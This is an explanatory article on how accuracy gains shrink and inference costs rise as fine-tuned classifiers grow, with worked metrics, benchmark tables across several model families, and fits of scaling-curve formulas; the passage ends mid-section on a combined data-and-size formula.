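# Choosing the size of a fine-tuned classifier: shrinking accuracy gains and rising inference cost

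## What a fine-tuned classifier is and what its size changes

A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained model that a team has trained further on labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters often work this way, as do systems that route customer complaints to departments or sort patents by technical field. Most pretrained models used for this come in several sizes, so the team has to choose one.

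A team typically has several thousand labelled examples, a model family in six sizes, and a stream of inputs that will continue for as long as the product exists. The largest model will probably make the fewest mistakes, but it will also be the slowest and most expensive to run on every input. In *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, which describes an industry-wide test of how fast systems run trained models, Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019) write that giving up 1% of accuracy to halve a system's total cost is sensible for finding cat photos but risky for detecting pedestrians from a self-driving car.

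### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the classification head

Pretraining comes first, and the team that chooses a size almost never does it. A laboratory trains a model to fill in missing pieces of a very large body of unlabelled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google model that set the pattern for text classifiers and was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The researchers picked 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to recover the originals from the text on either side. The text needs no labels because the hidden words are themselves the right answers. The pretrained model's weights encode a good deal about language in general but nothing about any particular set of classes.

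Fine-tuning starts from those weights instead of random ones. The team adds a classification head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of an input into one score per class. In the smaller version of BERT, that representation is a list of 768 numbers, so a head for three classes adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights to a model with about 110 million. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Training then passes over the labelled examples a few times and adjusts all the weights, old and new, to raise the probability of the correct class. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour per task on a single Cloud TPU, a processor that Google rents out, or a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor. Pretraining takes days or weeks on much more hardware, so teams that could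 never pretrain a model can still fine-tune one.

BERT is an encoder, a model that processes the whole input at once and produces its answer in a single pass. Its representation of each word draws on the words before and after it. BERT's designers placed a special marker at the start of every input and attached the head to the representation at that position. A generative model, the kind behind chatbots, is pretrained to predict the next word, so each position draws only on what came before it. Only the last position can draw on the whole input, so Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) attach their head there in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*. They also test a method with no head, in which they train the model to write the name of the class in reply to a prompt. The software then has to restrict the output to the permitted labels, whereas a head can only output the classes it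 was built with.

With large generative models, teams often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small added matrices. A model with 3.2 billion weights may then have only about 12 million that change during training. This saves memory during training but not afterwards, because every prediction still uses all 3.2 billion weights, so the total is what matters when choosing a model's size.

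### Parameter count and size families

A model's size, or parameter count, is the number of its learned weights, abbreviated as 17M for 17 million or 1B for one billion. At the common precision of two bytes per weight, a 17M model takes up 34 megabytes and a 1B model 2 gigabytes.

A size family is a set of models built with the same design, data and recipe that differ mainly in parameter count. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Ettin, with sizes of 17M, 32M, 68M, 150M, 400M and 1B. The smallest has 7 layers and represents each token with 256 numbers, while the largest has 28 layers and uses 1,792 numbers. Each size has an encoder version and a generative version, which differ only in the pretraining task and in whether a position can use later text. The family is not perfectly uniform, because Weller and colleagues ran short of computing time and trained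 the 1B models on a third as much text as the others.

Parameter count is a rougher measure of running cost when the models come from different families. Every text model has a lookup table with one row for each entry in its vocabulary. Fetching a row takes almost no compute, whereas the weights in the layers are used in a calculation for every token. MiniLM L12, a small encoder, has about the same total parameter count as the 32M Ettin encoder, but it has 21M weights outside the lookup table and Ettin has 12M. A team that compared the two on total size alone would expect similar running costs and might not get them.

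### Accuracy, error rate and F1

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a model with 40 correct predictions and 10 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 80%. The error rate is the share that are incorrect, here 20%. A point is one percentage point of accuracy.

When accuracy is already high, the difference in percentage points understates how much better one model is than another. Going from 95% to 96% cuts the error rate from 5% to 4%, which removes a fifth of the mistakes. On a million items, that means 40,000 mistakes instead of 50,000, and a team that employs five people to correct them could manage with four. Going from 70% to 71% also removes 10,000 mistakes per million items, but that is only about 3% of the original 300,000. At 99%, a gain of half a point removes half the mistakes, although that is only 5,000 per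 million.

If every mistake costs the same to fix, the money saved on corrections is proportional to the number of errors avoided, so a percentage point of accuracy saves the same amount whatever the starting accuracy. The share of errors removed is a better measure of how much of the remaining difficulty the larger model has overcome.

Accuracy fails in another way when one class is rare. If only 1% of items are positive, as Google points out in its course for developers, a model that always answers "negative" scores 99% and is useless. Precision and recall deal with this. Suppose a filter processes 1,000 emails, of which 100 are spam, and flags 80, of which 60 really are spam. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right, 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of the real spam that the filter caught, 60 out of 100, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

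F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The example filter has an F1 of about 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A filter with perfect precision and 10% recall gets an F1 of 18%, where an ordinary average would give 55%. The example filter's accuracy is 94%, but a filter that flagged nothing would reach 90%.

Precision and recall also depend on the threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. A higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms and more missed spam. Two model sizes at the same threshold can therefore differ in F1 partly because they balance these errors differently, so a fair comparison sets a separate threshold for each size.

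With more than two classes, the results can be combined in several ways. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions before computing F1, and it equals accuracy when each input has exactly one label and every class is included. Published results use all of these metrics. A point of macro-F1 does not convert into a fixed number of mistakes per million inputs, as a point of accuracy does.

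### Why compare sizes in doublings

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal differences, so the first four Ettin sizes would crowd into the leftmost 15% and the gap between 400M and 1B would fill more than half. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 17M to 34M is as long as the step from 500M to 1B. Gapminder's *Doubling scale*, a note on how that organisation charts incomes, explains the reason with the example of pay, where the size of a rise matters relative to what the person had before.

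The matching unit for accuracy is the gain per doubling, the number of points added each time the parameter count doubles. Here is an invented family in which every size is exactly twice the one before:

| Size | Accuracy | Gain per doubling | Mistakes per million | Share of mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20M | 88.0% | – | 120,000 | – |
| 40M | 91.0% | 3.0 points | 90,000 | 25% |
| 80M | 93.0% | 2.0 points | 70,000 | 22% |
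| 160M | 94.2% | 1.2 points | 58,000 | 17% |
| 320M | 95.0% | 0.8 points | 50,000 | 14% |
| 640M | 95.5% | 0.5 points | 45,000 | 10% |

Each model has twice as many weights as the one before. The first doubling adds 20M weights and raises accuracy by 3 points, while the last adds 320M and raises it by half a point. The gain per added weight has fallen by a factor of 96, and the gain per doubling by a factor of 6. The per-weight figure exaggerates the decline. It would halve at every step even if every doubling raised accuracy by the same amount, because each doubling adds twice as many weights as the previous one.

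The computation for one prediction grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count, so the accuracy gain from doubling the parameter count is approximately what a team gets for doubling its running costs.

Real families rarely double exactly, and the general formula allows for that:

gain per doubling = (accuracy of larger − accuracy of smaller) / log₂(size of larger / size of smaller)

Going from 150M to 400M parameters multiplies the size by 2.67, or 1.42 doublings. If accuracy rose by one point over that step, the gain would be 0.7 points per doubling. The Ettin range, from 17M to 1B, has five steps but 5.9 doublings. An average over a long range can also mislead. In the invented family, accuracy rises 7.5 points over five doublings, an average of 1.5 points per doubling, but the last doubling added only 0.5. A team deciding whether to move up from 320M needs the gain for that step.

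### The one-off cost and the cost of every prediction

A larger model costs more to train, tune and use. Tuning usually costs more than training because nobody knows in advance which training settings will suit a given task. For one set of benchmark tasks, Weller and colleagues tried five learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), four strengths of a penalty on large weights, two batch sizes and four training lengths, which makes 160 combinations per model. Each run takes longer on a larger model, and a search like this multiplies the difference by 160. Labelling the examples often costs more than the computing, but the same labels work for every model size, so this expense doesn't affect the choice between them.

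The cost of using a classifier depends on its speed, which is measured as throughput or latency. Throughput is the number of inputs classified per second when the system handles them in batches, so 30,000 documents in a minute is a throughput of 500. Latency is the time one request waits for its answer, such as the 40 milliseconds between a user pressing "send" and the filter returning a result. Throughput does not determine latency. A machine that takes 200 milliseconds to process a batch of 100 has a throughput of 500 per second, but each input in that batch waits at least 200 milliseconds. Reddi and colleagues measure throughput for jobs like sorting a stored photo collection and latency for jobs like autocomplete, where they use the 90th percentile, the wait that nine requests in ten do not exceed.

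At a fixed hourly rent, throughput determines the cost per prediction. A machine that rents for $1.80 an hour and classifies 500 inputs a second makes 1.8 million predictions an hour, so a million predictions cost $1. A model four times as large, with a quarter of the throughput, would cost $4 per million on the same machine.

Latency more often acts as a limit. *Energy and Latency First* (Bothe, Saffar and Varshney, 2026) studies classifiers that run on a phone and predict whether the network is about to move its connection to another cell. A new signal measurement arrives every 40 milliseconds, and a prediction that takes longer is useless, while finishing sooner has no added benefit. Energy use, however, adds up with every prediction, and the phone makes 25 a second, or 90,000 for every hour on the move.

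The two kinds of cost add up in a simple way. In the notation of *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026), a system with a one-off cost C and a cost c per input has a total cost, after T inputs, of

total = C + T × c

and an average cost per input of C/T + c. As T grows, the first term of the average shrinks towards zero and only c remains. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, use the same structure for the whole life of a language model and make the role of size explicit. Their training term is proportional to the parameter count times the amount of training text, and their serving term to the parameter count times the amount of text the model produces. For a classifier with a head, the number and length of the inputs take the place of the text produced. A doubling of size then roughly doubles both terms. The team that downloads a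 pretrained model pays only for its own fine-tuning, so its one-off cost is a small fraction of the one in Zhao and Ren's formula, and the cost per prediction overtakes it sooner.

Suppose the smaller model above costs $50 to tune and $1 per million predictions, and the larger one $200 and $4. A team classifying an archive of one million documents once would pay $51 with the smaller model or $204 with the larger, nearly all of it for tuning. A team with a billion inputs would pay $1,050 or $4,200, and tuning would make up about 5% of either bill.

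## How much accuracy each increase in size has added

Published results for models trained in several sizes give a rough idea of how much accuracy doubling the size adds. The most useful results come from Ettin, a family of text models that Weller and colleagues trained in six sizes. Hugging Face's announcement, *Ettin Suite* (2025), lists testing the effects of scale among the reasons for training so many sizes.

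### Ettin encoders on language tasks

Weller and colleagues fine-tuned every encoder on eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a benchmark of short English texts. The tasks include deciding whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. In another task, MNLI, the model decides whether the second of two passages follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| Size | GLUE average | Gain per doubling | MNLI accuracy | Gain per doubling | Share of MNLI mistakes removed |
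|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.2 | – | 79.5% | – | – |
| 32M | 83.5 | 4.7 | 83.4% | 4.3 | 19% |
| 68M | 87.2 | 3.4 | 87.0% | 3.3 | 22% |
| 150M | 88.9 | 1.5 | 89.2% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 400M | 90.8 | 1.3 | 91.3% | 1.5 | 19% |
| 1B | 91.6 | 0.6 | 91.8% | 0.4 | 6% |

The GLUE average rises by 12.4 points over the whole range. The first two steps multiply the size by four and account for 8 of those points. The last two multiply it by almost seven and add 2.7 points.

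The average is an awkward measure because it mixes accuracy with other scores. For CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, GLUE uses a correlation coefficient that is zero for a model no better than chance. For STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are instead of classifying them, and the score is the correlation with human ratings. CoLA alone rises by 13.5 between 17M and 32M, which accounts for 1.7 of the 4.3 points that the average gains at that step. The tasks are also not independent, because Weller and colleagues started the fine-tuning for three of them from their best MNLI model. MNLI is the cleaner test because its score is plain accuracy on three classes.

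On MNLI, each increase in size up to 400M parameters reduces errors by 17% to 22%, even as the accuracy gain in percentage points shrinks. The increase to 1B reduces them by only 6%.

The 1B encoder in that last step was pretrained on only a third of the usual amount of text. It is also wider than the 400M model but has the same 28 layers, while every earlier step added layers. The 0.4 points per doubling may therefore understate what a fully trained 1B encoder would gain.

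The generative versions of the same models offer a partial check, because the 1B generative model had the same shortened pretraining. From 17M to 1B, those versions score 77.6%, 80.4%, 83.9%, 85.6%, 88.2% and 89.9% on MNLI. The last step adds 1.7 points, or 1.3 per doubling, so the 1B model still improved with a third of the usual text. But a generative model learns from every token it reads, whereas an Ettin encoder learns only from the hidden ones, which were 30% of the text for most of its pretraining, so the shortage could well have hurt the encoder more. The generative model also had more mistakes left to correct.

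The encoder is more accurate than the generative model at every size, by 1.9 to 3.6 points. The 400M encoder also beats the 1B generative model, 91.3% to 89.9%. A team that has fine-tuned a 1B generative model for a task like MNLI might therefore gain more accuracy by switching to an encoder less than half the size than by moving to a larger generative model.

How quickly the gain per doubling shrinks also depends on which weights are counted. The 17M encoder has 12.9M weights in its lookup table, which takes little compute to run, and only 3.9M elsewhere. The 32M model has 1.9 times as many weights in total but 3.2 times as many outside the table. If only the weights outside the table are counted, the MNLI gains per doubling are 2.3, 2.0, 1.6, 1.3 and 0.3 points. They still shrink at every step, but the gains at the smallest sizes are lower than when all weights are counted.

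Weller and colleagues reported the best score from each model's 160 tuning runs on each task. The best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the same model would get on new examples. Every size had the same search, so much of this inflation should cancel in the difference between two sizes. Any inflation that remains is less of a concern for a gain of 3.9 points than for a gain of 0.5.

### Generative models on card transactions

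Mastercard runs a fine-tuned 8B model that turns the text of a card transaction into labelled fields. The company had reason to look for a smaller model because of this one's memory use and speed. In *How Small Can You Go?*, Huang, Drietomský and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from 270M to 8B for the same job. Given a string such as "SQ* WAL-MART #1234", the model should label "SQ*" as the payment intermediary and the rest as the merchant's name. The ten fields also include street, city and phone number. The task is close to classification, because the model mostly decides which category each piece of text belongs to.

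The researchers trained the models on 6,125 labelled transactions and scored them on 1,213 others. They fine-tuned with LoRA and tried two prompts, a short one and a longer one that added an instruction to analyse the text first and an explicit output format. The F1 in the table pools all ten fields, and a record counts as fully correct only if every field is exactly right. The last column gives throughput on one Nvidia desktop machine processing four records at a time. Each row shows the model's best-scoring setup.

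| Model | F1 | Records fully correct | Records per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 87.35 | 73.1% | 4.09 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 93.93 | 85.2% | 2.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96.24 | 90.0% | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 94.75 | 87.6% | 1.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 95.18 | 89.6% | 1.27 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 96.60 | 91.7% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.75 | 91.5% | 0.50 |

Google's Gemma 3 behaves much as Ettin does. Going from 270M to 1B adds 6.6 points of F1, or 3.5 per doubling, and going from 1B to 4B adds 2.3 points, or 1.2 per doubling. The share of fully correct records rises faster than F1, by 12 points and then by 5, because one wrong field makes the whole record count as wrong. A system that needs fully correct records would therefore gain more from the larger model than the F1 column suggests.

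In Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, by contrast, the gains grow with size. The step from 0.8B to 2B adds 0.4 points and the step from 2B to 4B adds 1.4, so the gain per doubling rises from 0.3 to 1.4. Part of this comes from the prompts, since the 4B model did best with the short prompt and the smaller two with the long one. But every size was run with both prompts and two output templates, and the second step adds more than the first in all four combinations. Three sizes and 1,213 records are too few to settle whether Qwen's gains per doubling really increase with size.

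The study includes only one Llama model, so there is no way to measure how accuracy changes with size in that family. The Llama model's F1 is 0.15 points higher than Qwen 4B's, but it gets slightly fewer records fully correct.

All the F1 scores in the table are probably a little high, because Huang and colleagues saved each model twelve times during training and reported the version with the highest F1 on the test set. They call this an "oracle" choice, since a team deploying a model has to pick a version before knowing how it will do on new transactions. Changing only the prompt moved the 4B Qwen model's score by 0.45 points, about as much as Qwen gained from 0.8B to 2B. Choices like these could explain that gain, but Gemma's gains are too large for them to explain.

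Speed does not fall in proportion to size. Gemma 1B has 3.7 times the weights of the 270M model and runs at a little over half its speed, while the 4B model takes 3.5 times as long per record as the 1B. Llama 8B has twice the weights of Qwen 4B but is only 1.2 times slower, so memory is a better reason than speed for Mastercard to replace it. All of these speeds are low because the models generate their answers one token at a time. A classifier with a classification head needs only one pass per input and would run much faster on the same machine.

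Comparing sizes by prompting alone can also overstate the benefit of a larger model, because its advantage at following unfamiliar instructions can mostly disappear with fine-tuning. In this study, the best F1 scores for the three Gemma sizes before fine-tuning were 0.5, 25.7 and 62.1. Fine-tuning every size on 6,125 examples narrowed the gap between the smallest and largest from 62 points to 9 for Gemma, and from 49 points to 2 for Qwen.

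### Image classifiers

The Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a text model processes tokens. *Learning Hierarchical Patch Splitting Policies for Faster Vision Transformers* (2026) uses three sizes of ViT, already fine-tuned on ImageNet, as baselines for a method that reduces computation on the less informative patches. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The parameter counts below come from *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a book-length survey.

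| Model | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Gain per doubling | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86M | 85.1% | – | 3,310 |
| ViT-L | 307M | 87.9% | 1.5 | 883 |
| ViT-H | 632M | 88.3% | 0.4 | 441 |

ViT-B and ViT-L differ in patch size as well as model size. ViT-B uses patches 16 pixels wide, while ViT-L and ViT-H use 14, so the same image gives ViT-L 256 patches and ViT-B 196. Released ViT models also come from several pretraining recipes, which could account for some of the accuracy gap. The step from ViT-L to ViT-H is a cleaner comparison because both use the same patch size. It halves throughput and removes about 3% of the mistakes.

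Increasing the image width from 224 to 336 pixels raised ViT-L's accuracy to 88.2% and reduced its throughput to 395 images a second. ViT-H has nearly the same accuracy and throughput with the smaller images. A team that has no larger model available, or cannot fit the next one in memory, may be able to get a similar gain by using larger images.

ConvNeXt, a model family with a different design, shows a similar pattern. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) lists results for four sizes, all pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the standard one. The models with 29M, 50M, 198M and 350M parameters reach 82.9%, 84.6%, 86.6% and 87.0% accuracy, so the gain per doubling in size falls from 2.2 points to 1.0 and then 0.5.

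The most complete recent table is for Meta's DINOv3, but the researchers froze the pretrained weights and trained only a classification head on top. This takes less computation than fine-tuning and is usually somewhat less accurate. *DINOv3* (2025) gives the scores on ImageNet-ReaL, which has the same photographs as ImageNet but with corrected labels that allow more than one right answer. In *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026), other researchers trained heads for four of the same models and scored them on the ordinary labels. Both sets of results below are for images 512 pixels wide.

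| Model | Parameters | ImageNet-ReaL | Gain per doubling | ImageNet | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21M | 87.0% | – | 78.8% | – |
| ViT-S+ | 29M | 88.0% | 2.1 | 81.2% | 5.2 |
| ViT-B | 86M | 89.3% | 0.8 | 84.2% | 1.9 |
| ViT-L | 300M | 90.2% | 0.5 | 86.7% | 1.4 |
| ViT-H+ | 840M | 90.3% | 0.1 | – | – |

The same models on the same photographs gain two to three times as much accuracy per doubling in size under the ordinary ImageNet labels as under the corrected ones. Some of the gain under the ordinary labels may come from larger models learning which of several defensible answers the original labellers chose. The ReaL results may also flatten at the largest sizes because Meta trained a 7B model first and then distilled the smaller ones from it, training them to reproduce its outputs. The 840M model already performs about as well as the 7B model, so it had little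 left to copy. There is more room for improvement on ImageNet-R, a harder test made up of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, where the step from 86M to 300M adds 11.4 points.

*FOVI* (2026) provides the missing comparison for the largest of the five, ViT-H+, using ordinary labels and smaller images. ViT-S+ scores 79.4% and ViT-H+ 87.1%, an average gain of 1.6 points per doubling in size over 4.9 doublings. ViT-H+ needs 28 times the computation per image, but it took only 6.7 times as long to process a batch of 64 on an Nvidia H100.

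Accuracy also depends on how the classification head is trained. *CanViT* (2026) reports 81.4% on ordinary ImageNet for the frozen 21M-parameter DINOv3 model with a newly trained head, while the table lists 78.8% for the same weights and image size. This 2.6-point difference is larger than the gain from moving up to ViT-S+. A size curve pieced together from several papers can therefore show gains that come entirely from differences in head training, or hide real gains from size.

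### What the families have in common

Setting the first and last steps side by side shows how far the pattern holds.

| Family and test | Sizes | Gain per doubling, first step | Gain per doubling, last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin encoders, MNLI | 17M to 1B | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Ettin generative models, MNLI | 17M to 1B | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3, merchant extraction | 270M to 4B | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3.5, merchant extraction | 0.8B to 4B | 0.3 | 1.4 |
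| ViT, ImageNet | 86M to 632M | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 29M to 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet-ReaL | 21M to 840M | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The larger model scored higher at every step in these families, and in all but Qwen the last doubling added less than the first. The last step added between 0.1 and 1.5 points.

The parameter count at which the gains become small varies a great deal between model families. Gemma gained 3.5 points per doubling between 270M and 1B, while the Ettin encoders gained 0.4 on their last step, which is in the same range. The starting score doesn't predict this point either. Ettin's 68M encoder and Gemma 270M both score about 87 on their own tests, but the next step up added 1.9 points per doubling for Ettin and 3.5 for Gemma. A team can therefore expect gains to shrink within its own model family, but it can't tell from these tables where they will become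 too small to matter. Fitting a curve to the results from its own first few sizes is a better guide.

### Comparisons across families

Comparing models from different families can overstate the effect of size. In Weller and colleagues' tests on MNLI, the 110M version of BERT scores 85.4% and the 1B Ettin encoder, which is nine times as large, scores 91.8%, a difference of 6.4 points. But the 150M Ettin encoder scores 89.2%, so a team using BERT could gain 3.8 of those points by switching to a model not much larger, and only the other 2.6 come from scaling Ettin up. The larger version of BERT, with 335M weights, scores 86.3%, below the 68M Ettin encoder.

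Differences between model families of the same size can be larger than the gains from increasing size. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of image models, all with 307M parameters, by training a simple classifier on top of each frozen model for each of 18 datasets. The average accuracy was 66.0% for the original ViT, 78.0% for DINOv2, 79.4% for AIMv2 and 79.8% for DINOv3. The gap of nearly 14 points between the original ViT and DINOv3 is larger than the gain of the Ettin encoders on MNLI between 17M and 1B parameters.

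Much of the difference in accuracy between models comes from pretraining. *Multibranch Ensemble Head in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares models that sort photographs of cucumber plants by growth stage. A ConvNeXt-Tiny model reached a macro-F1 of 95.9 when pretrained on labelled images and 96.8 with DINOv3-style pretraining. A small DINOv2 model with a specially designed head scored 97.8, while a conventionally pretrained ViT-L more than ten times its size scored 97.9.

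Across model families, a smaller classifier can score higher than a larger one. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compares classifiers for images of gastrointestinal disease. The 4.9M-parameter MobileViT-S scored 95.5%, the 23.5M ResNet50 93.8% and the 85.8M ViT-B/16 92.3%. MobileViT-S was also the fastest in batches on a graphics processor, at 444 images a second against 88 for ViT-B/16. On images from another collection, however, ViT-B/16 came first with 79.6%, more than a point ahead of the other two. Because the models come from different families, these results are not good evidence that extra parameters make a classifier either less accurate or more robust.

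Huang and colleagues give the same caution about their own table, where Qwen 0.8B beats Gemma 1B. The two families differ in design, pretraining data, tokenizer and instruction training, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. Such comparisons still help in choosing a family. A team can test several at one size it can afford, then measure the gain from extra size within the best one.

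## Fitting a curve and predicting the gain from the next size

A team that has fine-tuned a few sizes of a model can fit a curve to the scores and use it to estimate the score of a size it has not trained. The estimate depends heavily on the formula chosen for the curve. Three formulas are in common use, and they can agree to within a point or two over the measured sizes but differ by five points at a size four times larger.

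### Three formulas and what they imply

N is the parameter count and the error is 100 minus the accuracy, in percent. The other letters are fitted constants.

Logarithmic law: accuracy = a + b ln N

Power law: error = k N^−p

Power law with a ceiling: error = c + k N^−p

Each doubling of model size adds the same number of points, 0.69 × b, under the logarithmic law, but removes the same share of the remaining errors under the power law. If p is 0.15, that share is 10%, so a model with a 20% error rate gains 2 points from a doubling and a model with a 5% error rate gains half a point. The third formula adds a floor, c, below which the error cannot fall however large the model gets. Each doubling then removes the same share of the error above the floor, and accuracy approaches 100 − c.

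A power law with a small exponent is hard to tell from a logarithmic law over a narrow range of sizes. If N₀ is the smallest size and k the error there, the power law says that error = k (N/N₀)^−p, which equals k e^(−p ln(N/N₀)). For small x, e^(−x) is close to 1 − x, so

accuracy ≈ (100 − k) + k p ln(N/N₀)

This is a logarithmic law with b = k × p. With an error of 20% at 17M parameters and an exponent of 0.1, the next four doublings add 1.34, 1.25, 1.17 and 1.09 points of accuracy. A straight line between the first and last scores stays within 0.2 points of the curve, and few test sets are large enough to detect that difference.

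The logarithmic law adds the same amount of accuracy each time model size doubles, so it must eventually fail by predicting accuracy above 100%. It can still describe the sizes a team has measured fairly well, but it becomes unreliable when the team extends the line to larger sizes.

### Fitting the Ettin scores

This worked example uses the six GLUE averages that Weller and colleagues reported for the Ettin encoders, listed under "Measured" in the next table.

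For the logarithmic law, the first step is to express each size as a number of doublings above 17M: 0, 0.91, 2, 3.14, 4.56 and 5.88. The mean of these is 2.75, and the mean score is 86.87. The slope of the best straight line comes from multiplying each size's distance from the mean size by its score's distance from the mean score, adding up the six products (49.7), and dividing by the sum of the squared size distances (24.7). The result is 2.01 points per doubling. The line passes through the two means, so its value at 17M is 86.87 − 2.01 × 2.75, or 81.3. Written with a natural logarithm, the fit is

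score = 81.3 + 2.90 ln(N/17M)

The line has an R-squared of 0.89, meaning it accounts for 89% of the variation in the scores, but its errors follow a pattern. The measured scores are below the line at both ends and above it in the middle, so the real relationship is curved.

The power law also becomes a straight line if one takes the logarithm of both sides, because ln(error) = ln k − p ln N. The same arithmetic on the logarithms of the six errors gives

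error = 19.0 (N/17M)^−0.22

Each doubling then removes 14% of the errors. This curve bends in the right direction but not by enough.

The formula with a ceiling has no such shortcut, because the floor is unknown. One way to fit it is to pick an exponent, run a straight-line fit of the error against (N/17M)^−p, note the sum of the squared misses, and repeat with other exponents until that sum stops falling. For the GLUE averages the best result is

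error = 7.4 + 13.4 (N/17M)^−0.62

The table shows the measured score minus the fitted one for each formula.

| Size | Measured | Logarithmic | Power law | Power law with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.2 | −2.1 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| 32M | 83.5 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 68M | 87.2 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| 150M | 88.9 | +1.2 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| 400M | 90.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 1B | 91.6 | −1.6 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

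The GLUE average combines accuracy with other metrics, so 100 minus the average is only loosely an "error". Fitting the same three formulas to MNLI accuracy gives similar results. The logarithmic slope is 2.06 points per doubling with an R-squared of 0.91, the power law has an exponent of 0.23, and the third formula becomes error = 6.5 + 14.1 (N/17M)^−0.55.

| Test | Formula | Largest miss | Gain from 1B to 2B | Score at 4B |
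|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | Logarithmic | 2.1 | 2.0 | 97.2 |
| GLUE average | Power law | 1.8 | 1.1 | 94.3 |
| GLUE average | Power law with ceiling | 0.3 | 0.4 | 92.2 |
| MNLI | Logarithmic | 1.9 | 2.1 | 97.6 |
| MNLI | Power law | 1.5 | 1.1 | 94.6 |
| MNLI | Power law with ceiling | 0.3 | 0.5 | 92.8 |

The logarithmic forecasts are not believable. Going from 400M to 1B parameters added only 0.6 points per doubling on GLUE and 0.4 on MNLI, but the logarithmic fit predicts three to five times as much for the next doubling. It would exceed the maximum score of 100 at about 10.5B parameters on GLUE and 9B on MNLI, which are common sizes for generative models.

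The third formula fits best, but it has three constants fitted to only six data points, so it could follow almost any smooth curve that flattens. The data also determine its constants only loosely. On GLUE, a floor of 7 with an exponent of 0.56 stays within 0.6 points of every score and predicts 92.4 at 4B instead of 92.2. Leaving out the 1B encoder, which had only a third of the usual pretraining text, changes the forecast more. The MNLI floor drops from 6.5% to about 5.5%, and the forecast for 4B rises from 92.8% to 93.4%. The five remaining points also predict 92.4% for a 1B encoder, where Weller and colleagues measured 91.8%. The shorter pretraining may explain the shortfall, or the five-point curve may predict too high an accuracy.

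### More sizes do not settle the formula

Most teams will train fewer than six sizes, and even a larger experiment left the question open. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained two families of small image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 training photographs, 32 pixels wide, in 100 classes. One family was a plain convolutional network in eight sizes from 22,000 to 4.7M parameters, and the other was MobileNetV2, a design for phones, in ten sizes from 214,000 to 19.8M. They changed only the width of the networks and trained each size five times from random starting weights, for a total of 90 runs.

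A power law relating error rate to model size fitted both families fairly well, with R-squared values of 0.965 for the plain network and 0.914 for MobileNetV2. The exponents were 0.156 and 0.106, so doubling the size removed about 10% and 7% of the errors, respectively. But Alnemari and colleagues warn that R-squared values from eight and ten sizes are not enough to distinguish a power law from other smooth curves, including a logarithmic one.

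The exponent also changed with model size, which the fits did not show. When the researchers computed it separately for each pair of neighbouring sizes, the plain network's exponent fell steadily from 0.23 among the smallest models to 0.10 near 5M parameters, whereas a single power law would have kept it constant. MobileNetV2's exponent varied erratically at small widths, going from 0.44 to 0.08 and back up to 0.23 in all five repeats, which the researchers could not explain. At the top of the range, increasing the size from 9.0M to 19.8M parameters raised the family's accuracy only from 70.01% to 70.15%. Repeated runs of the larger model varied by about 0.3 points, so the gain could easily be zero.

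A team cannot apply these exponents to fine-tuning, because the networks were trained from scratch on 50,000 tiny images. The experiment does show that a curve can look regular over two orders of magnitude and then flatten. Someone who had stopped at 2.4M parameters, where MobileNetV2 scored 67.0%, would have had little reason to expect that eight times as many parameters would add only three points.

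### Where the floor comes from

The formula with a floor goes back to a study from 2019, before most of today's large models existed. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, trained image classifiers and language models on nine datasets, varying both the size of the network and the amount of training data. With a fixed amount of data, the error fell roughly as a power law in size and then levelled off, at a height that depended on how much data there was. With a fixed size, more data had the same effect, and the height of the plateau depended on the size. They combined the two patterns in one formula, in which n is the number of training examples:

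error = c∞ + j n^−q + k N^−p

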